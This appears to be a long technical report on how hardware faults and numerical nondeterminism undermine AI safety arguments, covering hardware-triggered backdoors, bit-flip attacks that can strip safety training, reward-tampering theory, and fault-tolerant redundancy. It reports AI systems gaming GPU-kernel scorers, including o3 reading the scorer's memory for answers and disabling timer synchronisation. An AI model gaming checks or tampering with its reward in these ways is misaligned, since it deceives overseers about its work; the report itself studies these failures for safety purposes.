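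Higher precision doesn't prevent the attack. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared the same language models across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size (the number of requests processed together). It recommends 32-bit numbers to make results easier to reproduce. This helps against accidental differences because smaller rounding errors change the outcome of fewer near-ties, but someone who controls the weights can make a tie close enough that even the smaller errors change its outcome.

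Möller and colleagues tried several defences. The backdoors kept working when a little random noise was added to each input, but quickly failed once the noise exceeded about a thousand times the smallest possible change in a number. Changing the batch size removed nearly all the backdoors in some set-ups and almost none in others. The table shows how often the backdoors still worked after two other defences, which were running parts of the model at lower precision and fine-tuning it (training it a little more) on clean data.

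| Defence | Vision Transformer | ResNet-18 | EfficientNetV2-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower precision in parts of the model | about 25% | about 10% | about 20% |
| One step of fine-tuning | 6.0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Three steps of fine-tuning | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0% |

Fine-tuning is clearly the best of these, and Möller and colleagues recommend changing the model before deployment. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so anyone relying on an analysis of the original weights must either repeat it or show that its conclusions still hold after a few training steps. Fine-tuning before the analysis avoids this problem.

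### When the weights in memory change

Step 2 requires the weights in memory to match those in the file. A bit flip in the weights after the model is loaded breaks that match until someone reloads them. Silent corruption during training doesn't threaten this step, because its effects are already in the file that the analyst studies.

As in the training experiments, the effect depends mostly on which bit flips. In a common 16-bit format with five exponent bits, flipping the last bit of a weight of 0.5 gives about 0.5005, flipping the sign bit gives −0.5, and flipping the leading exponent bit gives 32,768.

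In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) measured how one random bit flip affects a language model's accuracy. They ran three models of four to nine billion parameters on 13 tests, flipping one bit in either a weight or an intermediate result each time a model answered a question. Averaged over the models, accuracy fell by at most about five percentage points on any test.

Flips in weights did more damage on tasks that need long answers, because the model reuses the wrong weight for every token. On one coding test, average accuracy fell from 42.4% without a flip to 40.2% when the flip affected an intermediate result while the model was reading the question, and to 38.2% when it affected a weight. One of the models sometimes switched from English to Chinese after a flip.

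An average score can hide a few very bad cases. The largest drop that Huang and colleagues found for weights on that test, from 42.4% to 37.4%, could mean either that every answer got slightly worse or that the model failed completely about 12% of the time and was otherwise unaffected.

*Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports the full range of results from 500 trials on a small language model with 125 million parameters. In each trial, the researchers flipped three in every 10,000 bits at random and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Perplexity stayed close to normal in most trials, but it rose above 100 in 26 of them (5.2%) and reached 6,442 in the worst. The researchers also found single bits that could cause a similar collapse in performance when flipped alone.

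Larger models are harder to damage with a given number of bit flips. *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025) reports that after 5,000 flips, a model with 1.5 billion parameters answered only 4.8% of questions correctly, while one with 70 billion answered 58.4% correctly. But 5,000 flips is a much smaller share of the larger model's bits. Random faults occur at a rate per bit, so the larger model would have more of them and its advantage would be smaller.

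The effect of a bit flip depends on which bit changes. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) used Rowhammer to flip bits in the memory of an Nvidia A6000 GPU. Flipping the leading exponent bit of one weight reduced the accuracy of the image classifier ResNet50 from 80.26% to 0.08% in the worst of 50 attempts. Flipping one of the bits that store a weight's digits, rather than its exponent, reduced accuracy only to 80.24% in the worst of another 50 attempts.

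A harmful bit flip can leave a weight looking normal, rather than producing an obvious outlier such as 32,768 among weights that are mostly below 1. In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) considered only flips that keep a weight within the normal range for its layer. They tested seven language models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In the 16-bit format, the models originally scored between 53% and 77%, and flipping a single bit in each model reduced its score to 0%. The scores come from only 100 questions, but the drop is too large to be explained by sampling error.

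Guessing would give 25% on MMLU, so the damaged models had probably stopped producing usable answers, which users would quickly notice. Subtler damage is more worrying for safety. Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2024) found in *PRISONBREAK* that a few chosen bit flips can also remove a language model's safety training.

A random flip is far less likely to do serious harm than a chosen one. In the largest model, which has 14.8 billion parameters, Guo and colleagues found 40 bits that could each, if flipped, push its score below the level of guessing. The model has about 237 billion bits, so a random flip would hit one of those 40 about once in six billion tries. Other harmful bits certainly exist, since the search left out flips that produce extreme values. Still, an analyst who only has to consider random flips can reasonably expect most of them to leave the analysis roughly correct.

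### Which checks cover which step

The simplest check is a checksum, a short code calculated from every bit of the file. With a well-designed checksum, two different files will practically never have the same code. If the operator's code matches the analyst's, they have the same file, which rules out damage or tampering between analysis and loading. A checksum can't detect a backdoor that was already in the file or a bit that flips in memory after loading.

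Operators also often convert weights to a lower precision when they load a model, for example from 16 bits to eight. The weights in memory then intentionally differ from those in the file, even though the file's checksum matches. The analyst should study the converted weights instead.

To catch bits that flip after loading, the machine has to check its memory while the model is running. *LM-Fix* (2025) describes a system that detects and repairs flipped bits in a language model's weights, using less than a kilobyte of extra memory. It missed a very small share of single flips, mostly in the last digits of a weight. The missed flips did not meaningfully change the model's perplexity, so the researchers call them "silent safe." That seems right for ordinary use, but perplexity is an average over a lot of text, and Möller and colleagues' experiments with photographs show that a very small numerical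 change can matter if an input is close enough to a boundary.

Any check that runs at intervals also leaves a gap during which the model may use a wrong weight. Error-correcting codes (ECC) close most of this gap by repairing a value before the model uses it, although an attacker who causes enough flips can defeat them. Lin and colleagues ran their experiments with ECC off and report that it would have corrected their flips. ECC takes up 6.5% of the memory on the A6000 and slows machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%, so some operators leave it off.

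*SANAI* (2026) protects a model in software by storing check bits inside the weights. A protected version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct still answered 83.8% of questions correctly on ARC-Easy, a school science test, with 6% of its bits flipped at random. Unprotected models did no better than guessing when only 1% of bits were wrong. When an attacker chose which bits to flip in an image classifier, the protection cut the attacker's success rate to nearly zero for nearly all targets, though a few attacks still worked. Storing check bits inside the weights must change them slightly, so here too the analyst should work on the protected version.

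All of these checks concern step 2. A machine can store every weight correctly and still add numbers in a different order, run a badly compiled program or have a defective arithmetic circuit.

Fixing the order of additions is one way to support step 3. *Stochastic CHAOS* describes GPU programs that give bit-for-bit identical outputs however many requests the server processes together. An analyst who uses the same programs on the same kind of GPU can then study exactly the function that the deployed model computes, including its near ties. Faults also become easier to find, because any difference between two runs must have a cause other than rounding. These programs run somewhat slower, and their outputs may not match those from another kind of GPU.

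*TAO* (2025) instead allows results to vary. Its protocol checks whether each operation's output lies within a tolerance that allows for normal rounding on different machines. If two parties disagree about a result, they narrow the dispute to one operation and check it. This could expose a defective chip, a compiler bug or, if the checker starts from the original file, a badly corrupted weight. It would probably not expose a hardware-triggered backdoor, because both GPUs in those experiments rounded normally, and their different answers would both fall within the tolerance.

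The most direct way to avoid relying on steps 2 and 3 is to study the deployed machine. An analyst can record the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for a given input, while it runs. These numbers come from the weights actually in memory and the arithmetic the chip actually does, so they reflect both kinds of failure.

To find out where their backdoors arose, Möller and colleagues ran a model on one GPU up to a certain layer, copied the activations to a second GPU and finished the calculation there. They repeated this for each layer to see which ones moved the prediction from one class to the other. In the Vision Transformer, on an A100 and an H100, most of the change came from the first layer. In the other two models, many small differences in both directions built up across the layers. An analyst with only the weights file could not have discovered either pattern,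 because the weights were identical on both GPUs.

But recorded activations cover only the inputs that someone recorded, so they can't show that a model has no backdoor. Studying weights has a great advantage here, because it can in principle support conclusions about every input, including ones nobody has thought of. Recordings can show that the machine's results matched what the analysis of the weight file predicted for those inputs at that time, but a bit can flip immediately afterwards.

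Recording can also change the computation being recorded. It may change how the software groups its calculations, and therefore the order in which it adds numbers. It can also make a defective chip err less often, as it did with two of ByteDance's GPUs, so a recording could show fewer errors than the chip normally makes.

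## What do arguments about an intact reward channel assume?

Many AI systems learn through reinforcement learning, in which the system, called an agent, tries actions and learns to favour those that earn more reward. The reward is a number, and the reward channel is the hardware and software that calculate that number, store it and deliver it to the agent. For a cleaning robot, the channel might start with a camera, continue through a program that scores how clean the floor looks, and end in the memory from which the learning program reads the score.

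If the channel delivers wrong numbers, the agent may learn the wrong behaviour. Some researchers therefore try to design agents with no incentive to tamper with the channel. Others ask when an agent can learn the right behaviour even though some of its rewards are wrong.

### Agents with no incentive to tamper

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse incentives with diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. At each time step there is a state of the world S, an action A, a reward R and a stored reward function Θ, which turns the state into a reward. The agent's first action can affect its next reward in two ways:

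A1 → S2 → R2

A1 → Θ2 → R2

In the upper path, the agent changes the world and the reward function scores the result, as the designers want. In the lower path, the agent changes the reward function itself. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if it lies on a path from one of the agent's actions to its reward. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive to tamper, but it can't prove that one exists.

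Their example is a small grid on which an agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area. Its reward is

R = a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area).

The user wants only diamonds, so a should be 1 and b should be −1. The stored values wrongly reward rocks at first, but the user corrects them if the agent visits. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the sign of a or b. An ordinary reinforcement learner does best by setting both to 1 and collecting everything.

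In one of the proposed designs, the agent scores every future it considers with the reward function it has now, not the one it would have by then. Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to Schmidhuber's work on the Gödel machine. It comes in two versions:

- A preserving agent takes into account that a changed reward function would change its later actions. It leaves the tiles alone, but it also avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks.
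- An indifferent agent plans as if its current function will choose all its later actions, whatever happens to the stored values. It has no reason to avoid the user, so it ends up collecting diamonds.

The proofs explicitly assume, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. They also implicitly assume that the function the designers stored, the bits now in memory and the function the processor computes are always the same, since the symbol Θ stands for all three.

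A hardware fault can corrupt the reward even when the agent has no incentive to tamper with it. Suppose the user has corrected the values and a bit flip then changes a from 1 to −1, as stepping on the tile would have done. In the diagram, this adds a new cause with an arrow to Θ2 but no arrow from A1. No new path leads from the agent's actions to its reward, so every claim about incentives is still true, but the agent now keeps diamonds out of the goal area.

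Everitt and colleagues write that the choice between the two versions depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. A preserving agent has a reason to prevent bit flips, but once one has happened, it tries to stop the user from correcting the sign. An indifferent agent does nothing to prevent the flip but lets the user repair it. If people can't prevent every fault, the indifferent agent seems safer, provided somebody notices the error.

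Other designs depend on different parts of the machine's memory. A direct-learning agent assigns probabilities to what the user might want, rather than using a fixed reward function, and updates them as the user gives it information. If a bit flip changes one of these probabilities, later evidence will often correct it. But the agent also needs a rule for interpreting the evidence, and the designers must supply this rule because the agent never observes the true reward. If a fault reversed the rule, so that approval counted as disapproval, every new piece of evidence would make the agent more confident in the wrong goal.

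A counterfactual agent predicts which reward function it would now have if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, and pursues that function. It might disregard a corrupted reward function because it treats the stored function only as evidence. However, the harmless policy and the model it uses for the prediction are also stored in memory, so they could be corrupted too.

An agent can also leave the reward function alone and feed it false input, for example by taping a picture of a diamond to its own camera. One remedy is to base the reward on the whole history of observations and actions, which works only if the machine records that history correctly. Another is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the camera image. Everitt and colleagues point out that if the agent's model of the world changes and the reward function doesn't, the function can reward the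 opposite behaviour. For example, one model might store 90% confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), while another stores it as (0.1, 0.9). Their concern is retraining and tampering, but a fault that made the program read the two numbers in the wrong order would have the same effect, even with both numbers and the reward function intact.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau raised the concern about tampering earlier, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They imagined a "delusion box", a program that sits between the world and the agent's senses and that the agent can rewrite as it likes. A reinforcement learner can set the box to deliver the maximum reward of 1 forever.

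Let p be the agent's probability that such a box exists, and r the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least p. Not using it is worth at most pr + (1 − p), because the agent could get at most 1 if there were no box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

p > 1 / (2 − r).

Suppose a reward-seeking agent may have access to a box that lets it write its own observations. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it will use the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. Ring and Orseau argue that agents that seek a fixed goal or try to predict their observations would use the box too. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would keep observing the real world, because it can't learn anything from observations it has written itself.

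Orseau and Ring then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the best reinforcement learner behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code unchanged, since it needs that code to keep the box delivering a reward of 1. Such an agent would value reliable hardware, but not because it helps with the task its designers gave it. Even in this model, an infinitely fast "oracle" outside the environment executes the code, so execution can't go wrong even if the code changes. Orseau and Ring dropped that assumption in their 2012 paper, where the environment computes the agent.

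In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) explain why an agent might come to care about the channel. People may give a large reward because the world is in a satisfactory state, but the agent may conclude that sending the reward satisfied them. No observation can refute this, because the satisfactory state and the sending of the reward always occur together.

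A hardware fault could give a robot evidence for the wrong hypothesis about its reward. If the robot cleans the floor properly but a fault delivers a reward of 0 instead of 1, the result fits the hypothesis that only the delivered number counts. It also contradicts the hypothesis that reward always follows cleanliness, unless the robot allows for errors. Better hardware would remove this misleading evidence, but both hypotheses would still fit the rewards delivered without faults.

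One reply is to define the agent's goal in terms of its model of the world instead of its observations. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* concedes that this requires an accurate model, but argues that an agent with an inaccurate one will have much simpler problems first. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair. This argument is good for ordinary ignorance but less convincing for a bit flip, which can damage one part of a model and leave the agent competent at everything else.

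Other critics object that training a system with rewards doesn't necessarily make it want rewards. A defender of the argument replied in an online discussion that the motive doesn't matter, because an agent that uses rewards to refine its idea of success and then pursues success is still deliberately optimising reward. That seems right for an agent that keeps learning its goal from rewards while people use it, but the argument is weaker for a system that has stopped learning.

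### Learning when some rewards are wrong

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, accept that rewards will sometimes be wrong and ask what an agent can still learn. In their model, each state s has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function C determines what the agent observes:

observed reward in s = C(s, true reward in s).

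In an uncorrupted state, C returns the true reward. But a robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In the shower, C returns 1 whatever the true reward is. The researchers measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward the agent gets than an ideal agent that knows everything about its environment.

The paper proves that without any limits on C, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image. Suppose that baking cakes is truly worth 0.9, standing in the shower is worth 0.1, and the channel is accurate. In the mirror world, cakes are worth 0.1, the shower is worth 0.9, and the channel swaps the two values. The robot observes 0.9 for cakes and 0.1 for the shower in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Over t steps, its true rewards in the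 two worlds add up to t, so any gain in one world is matched by an equal loss in the other.

The researchers therefore add assumptions. The designers know that some states are safe, such as those in which the robot is back in the laboratory, and at most q of the other, risky states are corrupt. Even with these assumptions, and even if the agent can reach and stay in any state and high rewards are common, two corrupt states can be enough to make it perform very badly. With 1,000 risky states, its average regret per step can reach 0.999 out of a possible 1. An agent that tries to allow for corruption can do just as badly, because it learns a state's reward only while it is in that state and so has no other observation to check that reward against.

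The agent can learn if it can get information about one state from another, for example by asking someone in the kitchen whether it should stand in the shower. The researchers call this decoupled feedback. They prove that the agent can learn every true reward if, for each state, it can get information from a safe state or from more than 2q different states. If at most one state is corrupt (q = 1), three states are enough, because at least two of them will provide correct information.

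An agent without such feedback can limit the damage by optimising less hard. In a method called quantilisation, it picks at random from all the states with a high observed reward instead of going to the one with the highest. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and high rewards are common, its average regret is at most about 0.06.

These results suit a sensor that fails in certain places. They are much less useful if the error is in the reward function stored in the robot's memory. A wrong sign there corrupts the reward in the kitchen, the shower and the laboratory alike, so no state is safe and taking a majority vote doesn't help. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in the 2017 paper that, without their assumptions, even an agent with decoupled feedback can't tell a world with no corruption from one in which every state is corrupt in a consistent way. A reversed reward function produces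 the second kind of world, which is the mirror world in their proof.

### One wrong reward and one wrong sign

Suppose an agent has tried two actions a million times each. Action A has earned an average reward of 0.6 and action B an average of 0.5, so the agent prefers A. If a fault changes one of A's rewards from 1 to 0, A's average falls to 0.599999. It would take 100,000 such errors to lower A's average to B's.

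This works only because each error is small. A flip in the leading exponent bit can make a reward enormous, as it can a model's weight, and that one value would dominate the average. A program can prevent this by rejecting any reward outside the range 0 to 1. With that precaution, a single wrong reward does about as little lasting harm as most corrupted gradients.

Now suppose the program multiplies every reward by a stored factor of 1, and a bit flip turns the factor into −1. From then on, the recorded rewards average −0.6 for A and −0.5 for B. An agent that averages over its whole history will choose A about 91,000 more times before A's average falls below B's, and will eventually settle on B, the worse action. Collecting more rewards makes it more confident in the wrong choice, because every reward has its sign reversed and the errors don't average out. Repeating the calculation doesn't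 help, since the processor is correctly multiplying by the number in memory.

A random flip is unlikely to hit that bit. Modern reward functions are often neural networks. If one has seven billion 16-bit parameters and a single stored factor that sets the sign of its output, a random flip in its memory would hit that factor's sign bit about once in 112 billion tries. Flipping some other bits might have the same effect, for example by turning a subtraction into an addition, but most flips would only distort the reward.

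A software bug has already reversed a reward in a real system. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes how it happened when OpenAI researchers were training the language model GPT-2 to write text that people rated highly. The intended reward was r − p, where r is the predicted human rating and p is a penalty for straying too far from natural language. A code change introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced gibberish, since −r + p rewards the model for abandoning natural language. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model in effect maximised −r − p and wrote fluent text that people would rate as badly as possible.

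The researchers had told the human raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They suggested giving every rater a way to halt training, like the cord that workers at Toyota can pull to stop an assembly line.

A bit flip could produce the same result without any bug. If it flipped the sign of r before the program subtracted the penalty, the model would maximise −r − p. If it flipped the sign of the total afterwards, the model would probably write gibberish, which people would notice much sooner. How dangerous a sign error is can therefore depend on where it occurs.

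### Could a cosmic ray reverse an AI's goal?

The OpenAI incident led to a long debate on online forums about whether a similar error, perhaps caused by a cosmic ray, could make a very capable AI pursue the opposite of human values. Participants worried about outcomes worse than extinction, since reversing a goal that includes preventing suffering would produce one that includes causing it.

Several participants thought that most sign errors would simply break the system. One gave the example of a website that sorts comments by votes. Reversing the sort puts the worst comments at the top, but reversing the effect of each upvote puts comments that nobody has voted on at the top, which is odd but not the worst outcome. Similarly, an AI whose reward for exploring new strategies changed sign might stop learning. Others replied that GPT-2 had stayed fluent and had learned quickly after its reward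 was reversed, so nobody could count on a sign error making a system incompetent.

The risk also depends on when the error occurs. One participant estimated a less than one-in-a-million chance that an AI trained from scratch on a reversed goal would kill everyone before people noticed. In this person's experience, such systems usually fail to learn anything. The same participant thought the error more plausible in a system that already knew a great deal about the world and then received its goal as a piece of code, but doubted that anyone would build AI that way. Another participant lowered an initial estimate of roughly one in 3,000 about tenfold during the discussion, but found even the lower figure far too high for such a bad outcome.

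These numbers are guesses, and they mostly concern sign errors in general, not cosmic rays. The OpenAI incident is good evidence that a reversed reward can produce competent bad behaviour, but hardly any evidence that a particle could reverse one, because a programmer's mistake can change two signs at once and is present every time the program runs. Error-correcting memory would also repair a single flipped bit in a stored goal, as one participant noted, but it would preserve a programmer's sign error.

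Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed a different kind of protection on Arbital, a website about AI alignment. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, he argued that designers should keep an AI's design far away from any design that would cause an outcome worse than death, so that no small error could turn one into the other. He considered giving the AI the goal

U = V + W,

where V represents human values and W assigns an enormous penalty to something harmless and arbitrary, such as a piece of paper with a certain code written on it. If a cosmic ray reversed U, the AI would fill the universe with those pieces of paper. That would be a catastrophe, but no worse than other ways of destroying everything people value.

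Yudkowsky then explained why this version wouldn't work. An AI designing its own successor would see that nobody would ever write that code on paper unless W singled it out. The easiest way to prevent the penalised event would therefore be to leave W out of the successor's goal, which would remove the protection. He suggested penalising something that would occasionally happen anyway. His deeper solution was to avoid giving an early AI a full description of human values, and especially a description of the things people consider worse than death, because a system that doesn't represent those things can't easily be turned towards them.

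Forum participants also pointed out that the extra term helps only if the error reverses the whole of U. If it reverses V alone, the AI maximises −V + W and avoids the harmless pieces of paper while pursuing the worst outcome.

Stuart Armstrong suggested multiplying instead of adding. Let U be a measure of how good the world is, from 0 to 1, and let X be a trivial switch that the AI can set to 1 or −1. An AI that maximises X × U will set X to 1 and make U as large as possible. If an error makes it minimise X × U instead, it will set X to −1 and still make U as large as possible. This protects against a reversed goal, but not against a fault in the calculation of U. Yudkowsky's solution covers more kinds of error because it doesn't depend on where the fault occurs, though it also limits what the AI can do.

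### Exploiting the memory and clock of the scoring machine

AI systems have got undeserved rewards through software that ran as written. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to write faster programs for Nvidia GPUs. A scoring program checked whether each new program gave the right answer and measured how long it took. Sakana AI reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times, but users soon found that one of the supposedly fast programs was slower than the original.

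The company then acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit in the scoring code that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases. The scoring program had apparently calculated the right answer and left it in GPU memory that was then reallocated to the program under test. A program could therefore pass by doing almost no work and returning what was already there.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described a more direct exploit in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR asked OpenAI's o3 model to make a GPU program faster. The code o3 wrote searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer and returned it. It also disabled the command that makes the timer wait until the GPU has finished, so the measured time was far too short.

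*CUDA-L1* (2025), from the company DeepReinforce, reports a timing exploit that appeared during reinforcement learning. A GPU can process several queues of work at once, but the timer measured only the main queue. The model learned to put work in other queues, where it wasn't timed. About a third of its programs for 250 tasks did this, which made the average speed-up appear to be 18-fold.

The hardware executed its instructions faithfully in all three cases. Software isolation failed in the Sakana AI and METR cases because the program under test could reach the scorer's memory or change how its timer worked. In the DeepReinforce case, the timer measured the wrong thing. Everitt and colleagues would call exploiting that error gaming a badly specified reward, not tampering with the channel.

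Better hardware would not have prevented any of these exploits, and neither would a verified kernel such as seL4 by itself. A kernel can isolate code only if someone has set it up as a separate program with its own permissions, and here the code under test ran inside the scoring program. Running the two separately, clearing the memory between them and waiting for every queue to finish would have stopped these particular exploits. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation to remain sufficient as agents become more capable, so they prefer to remove the incentive to tamper.

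## Can a bound on the fault probability replace the assumption?

All four arguments need the premise that the hardware executes the program faithfully, and nobody can be certain of this for a real machine. One could instead assume that the chance of a relevant fault is at most e. A fault is relevant if it could change the result that the argument is about. If harm can't occur without a relevant fault, and the argument's other premises are true, then

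P(harm) ≤ e.

This weaker premise can be true of a real machine. But someone has to work out e for a whole program, get it low enough, and have good grounds for believing the answer.

### From single operations to a whole program

Some chip designers save energy by leaving out error checks, so parts of the chip occasionally give wrong answers. *Verifying Quantitative Reliability for Programs That Execute on Unreliable Hardware* (Carbin, Misailovic and Rinard, 2013) presents Rely, a programming language for such chips. The programmer marks which variables and operations may use the unreliable parts, and states how reliable each result must be. Rely then uses a list of how often each hardware operation is correct to calculate a lower limit on the reliability of each result.

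One example is part of a video encoder. It compares a block of 16 × 16 pixels with 20 blocks from an earlier frame and returns the number of the most similar one. For each pixel, the program subtracts one value from another, squares the difference and adds it to a running total. With all the reads from unreliable memory, this takes ten operations per pixel, and Carbin and colleagues count 2,564 for a whole block. Each operation is correct with probability 1 − 10^-7, so the chance that all of them are correct is

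(1 − 10^-7)^(20 × 2,564) ≈ 0.994885.

The programmer asked for at least 0.99, so the function passes. If it searched 40 blocks, the figure would be about 0.9898 and the function would fail. When the inputs may also be wrong, Rely multiplies the figure by the probability that they are right, so a bound carries over from one function to the next.

The calculation is cautious because it counts every fault as a failure, even if the encoder would have picked the right block anyway. The programmer therefore doesn't need to know what a fault would do, which is often harder to estimate than how often faults occur.

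Multiplying the probabilities assumes that faults are independent. Adding the 51,280 error probabilities instead gives 0.5128%, which is a valid upper bound even if faults tend to occur together and is only slightly above the formula's 0.5115%.

If an unreliable operation updates a value in a loop with no fixed limit on its length, errors can accumulate forever, so the only safe lower bound on the value's reliability is zero, which is the bound Rely uses. A monitor that watches an AI agent until someone switches it off runs such a loop. A useful bound for the monitor has to cover a stated period, such as a year, or the monitor has to keep restoring its data from a reliable copy.

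Rely also keeps part of the original assumption, since it requires the chip to fetch and decode instructions correctly, to jump to the right places in the program, and to check reliably that the program stays within its own data. A wrong jump could make the program do almost anything, whereas an arithmetic error gives a wrong number. Rely therefore covers an arithmetic fault like core 59's, but not the corrupted instruction pointer that could defeat a Gödel machine. Carbin told Muehlhauser (2014), in *Michael Carbin on integrity properties in approximate computing*, that compilers need rethinking as well, because they often replace one sequence of operations with an equivalent one that may be less reliable on an unreliable chip.

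The 10^-7 figure comes from published research on chip designs. For ordinary processors, measured fault rates are closer to lower bounds than upper bounds, so the list of hardware reliabilities is probably the weakest part of such a proof.

### Programs that survive any single fault

A fault bound can also limit the number of faults instead of their probability. To reach extremely low failure rates, Yudkowsky suggested proving that a program still works if any one instruction goes wrong. Walker, Mackey and colleagues at Princeton had already proved something close to this in *Static Typing for a Faulty Lambda Calculus* (2006). They describe a small programming language in which any value can suddenly change into any other, and prove that every program that passes an automatic check gives the right output despite any single change.

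Suppose a program should set x to 2 and print x + x. The protected version has three copies of x and calculates three sums:

x1 = 2, x2 = 2, x3 = 2

y1 = x1 + x1, y2 = x2 + x2, y3 = x3 + x3

The program then prints whichever value at least two of the sums share. If a particle turns x2 into 7, y2 becomes 14, but the other two sums are still 4, so the program prints 4.

An ordinary compiler can remove this redundancy, because it looks for repeated calculations and does them only once. It might calculate y1 and use it for all three votes. The program would still pass every test without a fault, but a single fault could change all three votes. Walker and colleagues discovered the problem while building a real compiler. They label the copies red, green and blue and reject any program in which a value of one colour depends on a value of another. A computer can run this check on the compiler's output,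 so nobody has to trust the compiler to keep the copies separate.

A related compiler protects programs by making three copies of their calculations. This slowed a set of standard programs by only 36% on average, although they did roughly three times the work.

The theorem has its own assumptions about hardware. It covers only values inside the processor and assumes that ECC handles errors in memory. It also treats the vote as a single step that never fails, and Elsman (2007) notes that this might require special hardware. Later work at Princeton on a protected assembly language allows for faults in the instruction pointer, but needs a highly specialised instruction set.

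The theorem also covers only one fault. To protect against a lasting defect like core 59's, the copies must run on different processors, and e is then the chance that two processors err before the same vote.

### What voting can achieve

John von Neumann worked out how much voting helps in his 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. They were published in 1956, when computers still used vacuum tubes that failed often.

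Suppose each of three copies errs with probability p at each step, independently of the others. The vote goes wrong if exactly two copies err, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three do, which has probability p³. Together this gives

3p² − 2p³.

If p is one in a million, the vote goes wrong about three times in a trillion steps. Over a billion steps, a single copy would make about a thousand errors, but three copies have a 0.3% chance of even one wrong vote. With five copies, at least three have to err at once for the vote to go wrong, and the chance of that is about 10p³ per step, or one in 100 million over the whole run.

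Voting among copies works only if the machine repairs the outvoted copy after every step. Otherwise the wrong value stays in that copy, and after a few million steps all the copies have probably gone wrong. Von Neumann warned that a machine might store its mistakes and perpetuate them.

Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, calculated the effect of voting too rarely. If parts fail permanently, a single computer has a 37% chance of surviving for its mean time to failure. Three copies with one majority vote at the end have only a 31% chance, because each copy is more likely than not to have failed by then. Dividing the computer into 60 modules, tripling each one and voting after every module raises the chance to 95%.

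These figures assume that the voting circuit never fails. If it errs with probability v at each step, the chance of a wrong output is about

v + 3p².

Triplication would be pointless if the voter erred as often as the copies, once in a million steps. If it erred only once in a trillion steps, it would add just 0.1 percentage points to the risk of failure over a billion steps. Such a low error rate is easier to achieve than it sounds, because a voter only has to compare bits and can be far simpler than a processor.

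Designers can also make three copies of each voter, so that the next vote corrects a voter's mistake. But each voter is another part that can fail. Lyons and Vanderkulk found that, with voters that are 99.9% reliable, their computer is most reliable when divided into about 1,000 modules. It then has a 98.8% chance of surviving and is six times its original size. About 67 modules are enough for a 95% chance, at 3.2 times the original size.

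Some component has to act on the final result, however many voters there are. Von Neumann noted that a machine with a single output can't be more reliable than its last component. In Johnson's radiation machine, that component might be the switch that turns on the beam.

Von Neumann got round this by replacing every wire with a large bundle and reading a signal as "yes" only if nearly all the wires in the bundle carry it. He imagined a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes that each err once in 200 operations. To average eight hours between errors, it would need bundles of 14,000 wires. That was impractical, but increasing the bundles to 17,500 would make errors another 1,600 times rarer. Redundancy can reduce errors this much as long as the faults are independent.

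### Faults that strike every copy

A common-cause fault makes several copies fail together. It could be a power surge, a design error in the chip, or a bug in the program that repairs the copies. If one fault in a thousand is of this kind and affects all the copies, they fail together with probability 10^-9 per step, more than 300 times the risk from independent faults in three copies.

| Set-up | Chance of failure per step | Chance of failure over a billion steps |
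|---|---|---|
| One copy | 10^-6 | almost 100% |
| Three copies, independent faults | 3 × 10^-12 | 0.3% |
| Five copies, independent faults | 10^-17 | 0.000001% |
| Three or five copies, one fault in a thousand shared | 10^-9 | 63% |

Adding more copies would not help, since a shared fault affects every copy and voting among them would not catch it. Shared faults would add no more than 0.3% to the risk only if at most three faults in a million were shared. To confirm this with 95% confidence, engineers would have to examine about a million faults and find none that affected every copy.

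The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli made the same point in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with three versions of a program, each of which runs once a second and fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, the chance that the system fails within an hour is about one in 100 million. If nobody knows how the failures are related, that chance could be anything from zero to about 1%.

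Butler and Finelli also discuss an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs. Separate teams usually write such versions, but these failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two chips from different manufacturers might similarly fail on the same difficult calculations, so using different designs probably reduces shared faults without eliminating them.

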